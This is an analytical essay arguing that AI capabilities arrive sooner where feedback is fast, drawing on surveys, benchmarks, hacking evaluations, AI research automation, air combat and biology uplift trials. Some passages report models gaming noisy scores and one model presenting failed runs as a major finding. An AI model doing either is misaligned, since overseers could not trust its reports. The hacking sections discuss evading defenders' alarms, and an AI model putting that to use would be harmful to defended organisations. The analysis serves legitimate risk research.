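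Chess and Go support the objection, and so does Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult. It is easy to simulate, and the surveyed researchers expected AI to beat the best players within three years, their earliest forecast. Levermore found that AI still hadn't done so after six and a half years.

The premise therefore has to be weaker. Affordable practice is usually necessary but not enough. This version still predicts that household work will come late, but it no longer predicts when Go should follow chess.

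### Broad gains on text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found much more even progress across tasks than we would expect if practice with automatic graders were the whole explanation. In that case, language models would improve greatly on tasks that have such graders and barely on the rest. Experienced workers rated over 60,000 model answers to more than 6,000 tasks with a text component, drawn from a US government database. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

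On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation and repair.

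Few of these tasks have a program that can grade them, so the results count against the strict feedback explanation. They are weaker evidence against a version that includes recorded text, since all the tasks draw on the same pretraining. The study also looked for jumps by task length and occupation, but it did not sort tasks by how easy they are to grade, which would have been a more direct test. It also left out purely physical work.

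### Cost, attempts and time horizons

In the illustrative figures used earlier, one attempt on a robot costs 20,000 times as much as one in a simulator, and a laboratory experiment costs 600 times as much as an attempt on a robot. The number of attempts can vary as widely. Learning to solve the Rubik's cube took about 140,000 times as much simulated practice as learning to walk, although an unknown part of that practice only made up for errors in the simulator. The two ranges overlap, so the second premise is unproven.

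Comparing progress across domains is another way to approach it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated it for nine existing benchmarks. The underlying model is:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

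Here *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the length of the task and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a β of about 0.6. A system with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 35% of two-hour tasks.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
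| Using desktops and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was a little under two years behind, and agents did reach human success rates on OSWorld in 2026. That looks more like a late start than slow learning. It fits the feedback explanation, because developers built good practice desktops later than coding environments.

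Poor vision could also have caused the delay. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, a test in which models can read a web page's underlying structure instead of viewing a screenshot, so vision was probably not the only problem.

Self-driving improved about a fifth as fast as software, despite the huge amount of driving that Tesla's cars do. Slow feedback may be part of the reason, because each time a car doubles the distance it can drive between failures, engineers need twice as much driving to observe the next one, and they can't speed up real driving. But companies also use simulators, so the slow progress could equally be due to the difficulty of driving.

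METR warns that nearly all benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also choose to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The comparison therefore includes very few tasks with expensive feedback, which matter most for this question. METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the comparison is hard to extend to the latest models.

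Time horizons are also meaningful only where longer tasks are harder. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, doubling a task's length lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.08, compared with METR's standard assumption of 0.6. METR's main analysis excludes any benchmark where this drop is below 0.25 for most models, so it would also exclude the study's much broader set of office tasks.

### What experts expected in 2016

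The third premise needs a measure of difficulty recorded before the dates were known. The 2016 survey comes close, although its forecasts may also reflect the researchers' views on data and funding. Later events can't have influenced the forecasts. The table converts the median forecasts to calendar years by adding them to 2016.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but still fall short of people in reliability |
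| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Unmet in February 2023, by Levermore's count, and now routine for chatbots |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | AI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 |
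| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including choosing what to prove | 2059 | AI proved long-standing open problems in 2026, mostly ones that people had chosen |

The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics, where progress came decades early, and in laundry, which is nearly five years late. Both errors are in the direction we would expect if capabilities arrive sooner where feedback is easier to get, because a computer can check a proof but no simulator handles cloth well.

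In 2019, the year before GPT-3, researchers still expected AI to fold laundry before it could write essays. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a repeat survey from that year. In one part, the median respondent gave AI a 55% chance of folding laundry at a human level within ten years and a 25% chance of writing the history essay. Only 16 people answered the laundry question, and 22 answered the essay question.

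The 2016 forecasts were still informative. Levermore scored them by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, so lower is better. They scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones. He also concluded that progress had been faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Slow progress in games fits poorly with the feedback explanation, although three of the six game-playing milestones he marked as unmet strictly limited how much the program could practice.

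### A rank comparison

The dated table near the beginning lists 11 tasks, which make 55 pairs. In four pairs, both tasks have the same year, leaving 51 in which one task clearly came first. A good explanation should correctly predict which task came first in those pairs.

For feedback cost, the tasks fall roughly into five groups, cheapest first:

- backgammon, chess and Go, which have exact and very fast simulators
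- Dota 2, StarCraft II and fluent text, which need heavier simulators or a huge store of records
- contest and research mathematics, where a program checks long attempts
- desktop computer use, with slow virtual machines and hand-written graders
- running and household work, with real robots

Moravec's measure of difficulty, the evolutionary age of a skill, sorts the tasks into three groups. Games and mathematics are the most recent, language is older, and tasks that depend on sight and movement (computer use, running and household work) are the oldest. Neither measure predicts the order of two tasks in the same group.

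The last four rows of the next table use only the tasks with a close match in the 2016 survey: StarCraft II, fluent text, both kinds of mathematics, running and household work.

| Measure | Tasks | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback cost | 11 | 44 | 0 | 7 |
| Feedback cost, with running in the second group | 11 | 41 | 1 | 9 |
| Evolutionary age | 11 | 27 | 2 | 22 |
| Expert forecasts | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
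| Feedback cost, with running in the second group | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert forecasts, without household work | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Feedback cost, with running in the second group and without household work | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Feedback cost does best on the full list, but the perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because I already knew the dates when I grouped the tasks and over half of the correct pairs come from placing three board games first. Running is also hard to place. Robots can learn to walk in 20 minutes in a simulator, which is an argument for moving running to the second group.

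The result also depends heavily on household work, which is involved in five of the experts' six errors. Without household work, and with running moved to the second group, the experts get eight pairs right and feedback cost gets four. Evolutionary age is almost always right when it gives a prediction, but it gives none for 22 of the 51 pairs. So the third premise holds for this list and this grouping, but a different choice of tasks could reverse it.

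### Easy questions about pictures

Visual perception is the best evidence for the difficulty explanation, because feedback on it can be easy to get. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A program can grade either answer by comparing it with a key.

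The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

Cheap grading has not been enough to eliminate these mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a bigger weakness. It included only visual questions that people could solve, yet the best of eight models answered 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly, even with three tries at each.

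A defender of the feedback explanation has two replies. One is that the first exam favours current weak spots, since each original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The other reply is that having answers that are easy to grade doesn't show that developers gave models much practice. A developer could settle this by generating a million pictures with known answers, training a model on them and testing it on new kinds of picture. If the model still miscounted mugs, perception would be hard in its own right.

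### Money, attention and computing power

The fourth premise fails if something else made both feedback and capabilities arrive early. Karpathy's rough formula, described earlier, includes three possible causes: economic value, training attention and data coverage. He also advises founders to look for valuable tasks that are easy to check but that the leading labs have neglected. That advice makes sense only if easily obtained feedback often goes unused.

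Problems attract researchers' attention partly because feedback on them is easy to get. Laboratories like problems on which they can measure progress, and many worked on games for that reason. In those cases, attention is one of the ways easy feedback leads to a capability, rather than a competing explanation. Money is more of a rival explanation, because demand for programmers would have drawn investment to coding however hard it was to grade.

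Two of the earlier cases help separate the effects of feedback cost and commercial value. Progress on Angry Birds was slow even though feedback was cheap, but the game had little commercial value. Self-driving had enormous commercial value, but its feedback was slow and expensive, and it has improved much more slowly than software. Neither commercial value nor cheap feedback seems to be enough for fast progress on its own, though two cases can't establish a rule.

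Computing power is a stronger rival explanation for the long-run order. The web held vast amounts of text years before GPT-3, but developers had to wait for faster chips and better methods, as they did with AlphaZero. But chips can't explain why robots lag behind language models today, since developers of both can buy the same ones. Computing power explains much of when capabilities arrived, while the cost of feedback better explains which ones were ahead at any given time.

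### When practice carries over

Skills learned on one task can also bring another forward, whatever its own feedback costs. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe this with an economic model in which work produces data as a by-product and some of that data is useful for other tasks. A machine's productivity at task *i* is:

productivity = fᵢ × (effective data)^η

Effective data is the task's own data plus a share of every other task's. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. The factor fᵢ can represent the rate at which the task yields usable data, which may be higher when results are easy to verify.

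Suppose coding has 100 units of data, and computer use and towel folding have 1 each. If a tenth of the coding data is useful for computer use, its effective data rises from 1 to 11. With η at 0.5, its productivity rises by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. If a thousandth of the coding data is useful for folding towels, effective data rises to 1.1 and productivity increases by about 5%.

In the model, closely linked tasks can form a core that machines take over quickly, while weakly linked tasks take much longer. If some chain of links connects every pair of tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all of them. This difference in timing matches the gap between software and household robots, but the model doesn't specify how strong the links are, and researchers still disagree about how far skills carry over from one task to another.

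Under this model, a lag might also end suddenly, because once a robot is good enough to sell, its ordinary work starts supplying data, as in Goldberg's proposal. The cost of feedback then depends partly on how capable the system already is, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

### An index that could test the explanation

A fair test would rate the feedback available for each task before anyone knows when AI will learn it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides such ratings for 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations. Its RL Feasibility Index estimates how easily developers could train a language model on each task with reinforcement learning.

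A language model first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If so, the task scores zero, as 43.9% of them did. Otherwise, the model rates it from 1 to 10 on eight points:

- how objectively someone can check the result
- how cheaply software can imitate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is visible
- how varied the task is
- how long its chain of decisions is
- how frequent and detailed the feedback is
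- whether programs can operate the tools directly
- whether the work leaves a product to inspect

The index is then:

(average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

An average rating of 7 gives a score of 67. Data entry keyers have the highest score, at 76, while dishwashers and stonemasons score zero. Computing and mathematical occupations average 56, and construction occupations average 8.

The ratings don't yet show whether feedback or difficulty matters more. Variety and long chains of decisions make a task harder to learn even when feedback is good, so the index mixes the two explanations. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight ratings, which may mean that tasks with good feedback also tend to be simpler. However, a language model that rates a task highly on one point may also rate it too highly on the others. The zero for physical work is an assumption, and it doesn't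 account for robots that learned to walk in simulation.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not compared the index with later progress, and they list checking it against actual automation as a next step. Two other language models gave very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97, but that shows only that the models agree with one another.

The feedback explanation is best tested on occupations where the index disagrees with an earlier one, which measures how much language models can speed up people's work. Across all occupations, the two indexes correlate at 0.91, largely because both give physical work low scores. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation falls to 0.38. Power plant operators and railway conductors score high on trainability but low on the earlier index, because their work gives quick, clear results but involves little text. Musicians and chief executives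 score low on trainability but high on the earlier index. If AI learns power plant operators' work long before chief executives' work, the feedback explanation will have correctly predicted the order, although part of that success would be due to the difficulty ratings included in the index.

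## Dangerous capabilities with fast feedback: hacking, AI research and air combat

A grader checks whether an attempt worked, regardless of what the skill is used for. A script that confirms an agent has repaired a security flaw is nearly the same as one that confirms it has exploited the flaw. So if fast feedback makes capabilities arrive earlier, harmful abilities whose success a machine can check within seconds or minutes should arrive before those whose results take weeks to appear or need an expert to judge.

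Hacking, AI research and air combat all offer at least some fast feedback, but they are not three independent tests of its effect. Air combat has little in common with the other two, but hacking and AI research both rely on writing code, so a model that codes well should be fairly good at both, whatever made it a good coder.

### Why a break-in grades itself

Hackers look for a flaw in software and use it to make a computer do something its owner forbids. A program can check whether each step worked. Many flaws make software crash, which the operating system records, and a login attempt either succeeds or fails. In training exercises, the organisers often hide a secret string of characters in a protected part of the system. An agent that submits the right string has broken in, unless it cheated, and a program can check the string in well under a second.

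A hacking target usually runs in a virtual machine, so it can be reset exactly, as a code repository can. Hacking is even easier to grade than ordinary programming, because a break-in succeeds even if the method is untidy, whereas an untidy bug fix may cause trouble years later.

Crashes also give an intruder feedback before an attack succeeds. An intruder can't exploit every crash, but each one shows where to look. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed about a quarter to a third of them. Their method involved no learning and, like Deep Blue, used a computer's speed to search.

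### Measured progress in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons on small, self-contained hacking tasks, using an 80% success threshold instead of the usual 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9.

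Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar acceleration when it used the usual 50% standard and timed ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimates as a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure the limits of newer models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt.

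AISI also compared its doubling time with the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks. The two are close, as we would expect if hacking were mostly coding skill. Feedback on hacking itself may therefore have mattered less than feedback on code.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to take over in many steps. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the agent to find, but Zero Energy had none (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

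| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weak defences) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, since 0.78¹² is roughly 5%. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For the first time on its ranges, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools.

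The security company Irregular tested two of these models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's ratings only roughly match how hard the challenges are for models. But both failed every challenge at the top level, which suggests that some targets are still too hard for models even when success is easy to check.

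OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

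### Practice targets and live ones

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. A result on this range therefore shows that a model can find a way through a network, but not that it can do so while people try to stop it.

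On a practice range, a failed attempt costs only some computing. On a live network, it may alert the defenders, who can block the intruder and repair the weakness. Suppose each failure has a 2% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that *n* failures all go unnoticed is:

0.98ⁿ

That is 36% for 50 failures and 0.2% for 300. An agent that needs hundreds of attempts could therefore succeed on nearly every cyber range but almost never against a company that monitors for attacks.

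Attackers can avoid part of this problem by practising on their own copy of a widely used program, which they can try to break into as often as they like. They can't copy a particular company's settings, alarms and staff nearly as well. If fast feedback determines which capabilities arrive first, AI should become good at finding flaws in common software before it becomes good at staying unnoticed in a defended network.

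The evidence so far is consistent with that prediction, but most of it comes from the easier half. AISI says it is developing ranges with active defences, which would test the other half. Live systems can be breached too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Defenders get the same feedback

A defender can also run an exact copy of a program and look for crashes. Grading a repair is almost as simple, since the original attack should now fail and the program's ordinary tests should still pass. Defenders can also often read private source code and attack their own systems without fear of being caught.

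However, fixing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. They report it privately, and PHP's maintainers publish a repaired version.

The danger lies in the time between publishing a fix and installing it on millions of servers, because the published fix gives attackers a strong hint about the flaw. Fast feedback speeds up the search for flaws for both attackers and defenders, and finding one may take only minutes of computing. It does much less to speed up repairs, because each site's owner still has to install the fix and check that nothing else breaks.

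Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people doing defensive work. The head start lasts only until attackers can download a similar model. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months. It later found that the gap had shrunk.

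### AI research: fast scores and slow choices

Some AI development work is as easy to grade as hacking. One example is writing kernels, small programs that carry out part of a model's calculations on a graphics chip. A grader only has to check a kernel's output and time it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that Anthropic's Fable wrote a kernel that ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised standard version. Claude Opus 4.8's kernel ran 14.4 times as fast, and GPT-5.5's ran 4.34 times as fast.

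Even with a clear score, agents can get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) ran the same research agent several times on the same task and found that the runs often levelled off at very different scores, even after much more computing. Each run tended to keep trying similar ideas. Papailiopoulos addressed this by copying the agent's files into several parallel runs, clearing the conversation history in each and continuing from the best one. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average normalised score by 66% over a single run with the same computing. The scoring didn't change, so the improvement came from a better search method, as with Go-Explore.

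Inventing a new training technique is much harder to practise. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each and a strong existing method to beat. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers published after the models' training data ended. After adjusting for slower training, they credited GPT-5.6 Sol with 15% of the human technique's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

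The models had a score to aim at, but each score required training another model, and the scores were noisy. Both models exploited the noise by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best. If luck shifts each score by about 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, so a useless method can appear to work.

Slow, noisy feedback explains only part of the shortfall. The technique was also difficult to carry out. Two newer models had probably seen the published technique in training, and they still failed to match its results.

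Choosing what to study has no comparable score. It can take years of work to learn whether a question was a good one, and researchers never learn what would have happened if they had picked another. Epoch AI's hand-graded tests come closest to measuring this judgement. In November 2026, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them poor graders of their own research. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre, a more narrowly defined job.

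In the previous round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. With no program to flag the mistake, it presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

A much larger experiment found the same division. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents that spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. They checked results reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

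### Does feedback explain OpenAI's 79% and 25%?

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research work without human help. From August 1 to October 18, 2026, they succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Both jobs are done entirely on computers.

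The time and effort needed to get feedback don't obviously predict this gap. A developer can time serving code and compare its output with a known answer, as with a kernel. A monitoring agent gets a constant stream of numbers from the training run, but it may take hours to find out whether a warning was justified. Going by feedback alone, we might expect serving code to have come first.

Task length is another possible cause. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In the model that METR uses for time horizons, this means that doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.46:

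ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54) − ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 0.46

The gap between 79% and 25% is 2.42 on the same scale, or about 5.3 doublings. Serving tasks would have to be roughly 40 times as long as monitoring tasks for length alone to explain it. That is possible if a monitoring task is a ten-minute check and a serving task takes most of a day, but OpenAI's figures aren't enough to tell.

The feedback explanation can be defended after the fact, though the same reasoning could have explained the opposite result. Serving code may be easy to test only in small pieces, because some faults appear only when thousands of machines handle real traffic, and practising there is slow and risky. Models' success with isolated kernels fits this account.

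The two kinds of success may not be equivalent either, because training runs probably go well most of the time, so an agent that usually reports no problem will usually be right. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices could affect its comparisons over time. The figures are therefore weak evidence either way, but they show that "digital work" is too broad a category for predicting what AI will automate first.

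### How much AI research does AI already lead?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as a measure of how much AI is building its own successors.

"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For these figures, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level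 of automation.

People leave more records of writing code than of deciding which projects to drop, so this method may undercount the work that is hardest to automate. In addition, the raters were Anthropic's own models. The rise over six months is probably more informative than the exact percentage, although it doesn't show whether tasks that can be scored quickly accounted for most of the rise.

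### Christiano on measurable goals

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, described a danger in this pattern in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly.
2. Many important goals are hard to measure, so people use substitutes. A police force can count reported crimes, for example, more easily than it can tell how safe people are.
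3. As AI improves, it gets better at reaching the measurable goals much faster than at reaching the others.
4. Institutions that rely on AI therefore drift towards the substitutes. The number of reported crimes might fall because people find it harder to report them.

The argument implies that in AI research, work to make models more capable will speed up more than work to make them safe. Capability researchers can often test an idea on a benchmark, but safety researchers may want to know how a model would behave if it had a real chance to escape human control, and no test can fully recreate that situation.

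Suppose that AI makes work with fast scores ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. If such work makes up a share *s* of a field, the whole field speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/10)

With illustrative shares of 70% for capability research and 30% for safety research, capability research would speed up by a factor of 2.7 and safety research by a factor of 1.4. Capability research would then move about twice as fast relative to safety research as before.

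The division isn't strict, because parts of safety research do have scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on tests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is useful progress, but it also fits Christiano's concern, since a developer can raise a refusal rate without learning how the model would behave in untested situations.

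Companies can also move people towards work that AI speeds up less. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Managers can therefore resist the incentive to pursue measurable goals, at least while people still do much of the work.

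### Air combat: from simulated dogfights to the X-62A

A simulated dogfight also gives fast feedback. The simulator tracks the positions of both aircraft, so it can score every moment of the fight and determine a winner within minutes. It also doesn't need to model contact with solid objects, because a fighter, like the racing drone Swift, should touch only air.

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against one another using only guns. A program did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its own plane's nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

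Heron estimated that its program had practiced for about 12 years of simulated flying, or 105,000 hours. Flying those hours in a real F-16 would cost about $2.8 billion, at a commonly quoted $27,000 per flight hour, and would destroy many aircraft because a beginner crashes often.

The contest left out much of what makes real air combat difficult:

- Each program received the other aircraft's exact position and movements, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and sensors.
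- There were no missiles, clouds or other aircraft.
- Heron's program often fired while flying straight at its opponent, an approach that safety rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision.
- The human pilot sat still in a virtual reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft move.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. In December 2022, AI programs flew it for more than 17 hours over several flights, including fights against simulated opponents. In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for the first time. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, but DARPA reported they never had to take over during the dogfights.

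DARPA announced the test in April 2024 but did not reveal who won. We therefore know that AI can fly a real dogfight safely under test conditions, but not that it can beat a good pilot in one. The August 2020 result counts as an early arrival only for a simplified, simulated version of the skill.

Getting from the simulated victory to a real aircraft facing a human opponent took three years. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Some of that time went on safety checks that any new flight software would need, so the reality gap doesn't explain the whole delay.

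In mid-2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested an AI program on a Gripen E fighter, in exercises where the opponent was too far away to see. Saab reported three flights, the last against another real Gripen. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

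## Dangerous capabilities with slow feedback: biology, persuasion and long-term strategy

A hacking agent can find out within a minute whether an attack worked. A biologist may wait days to find out that a batch of cells has died, and the head of a failed company may never learn which decision ruined it. The feedback explanation therefore predicts that harmful abilities that depend on laboratory work, human reactions or events years later will arrive after hacking.

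The table applies the earlier rule that 1,000 rounds of practice take at least 1,000 times as long as one attempt. The lengths are illustrative.

| Ability | Length of one attempt | Shortest wait for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a practice computer | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Changing someone's mind in a conversation | 10 minutes | 1 week |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 1 week | 19 years |
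| Running an organisation | 5 years | 5,000 years |

These waits apply only to a system that learns by practising the ability itself, so one that learns from records or from practising something else could skip most of them.

### Biology: written knowledge and laboratory skill

Biologists have written down much of what they know, so models learn it in pretraining. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on virology questions that include images, the model scored 58%. Human experts average 22% on the same test.

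Laboratory skill is harder to learn from text. It includes handling tiny volumes of liquid, keeping samples free of contamination and seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy. But a model can still be dangerous if a person does the physical work, so researchers have asked whether a model can help a beginner do it.

The largest public test is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use as a research tool.

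The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The graders didn't know which group had produced each sample.

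| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks (main result) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result was four people against five, which is not a significant difference. Of the three comparisons, only the last is statistically significant. Participants with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

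So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that models had no dramatic effect, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

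The clearest benefit from models was in growing cells, which is hands-on work, so they did not help only with book knowledge. The group with models fell behind at only one step, finishing the DNA assembly task. Part of that task is choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer, and the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. A program can check much of that choice quickly, so newer models may have got better at it without any laboratory practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows what a technique looks like.

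The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks, so we can't infer from the trial how much the models of late 2026 would help.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has to judge its newer models without a trial of that size for each one, and it uses two thresholds to do so. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

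From June to November 2026, Anthropic judged that none of its strongest models reached the higher threshold. As a precaution, it treated them as having reached the lower one. For Mythos 5.1, the company wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes, and it applied the matching safeguards anyway. The judgment therefore doesn't conflict with the trial, which measured the effect of older models.

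Whether models cross the higher threshold has been harder to judge. In June, Anthropic described its decision on Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated version of this threshold, so judgments before and after it may rest on slightly different standards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

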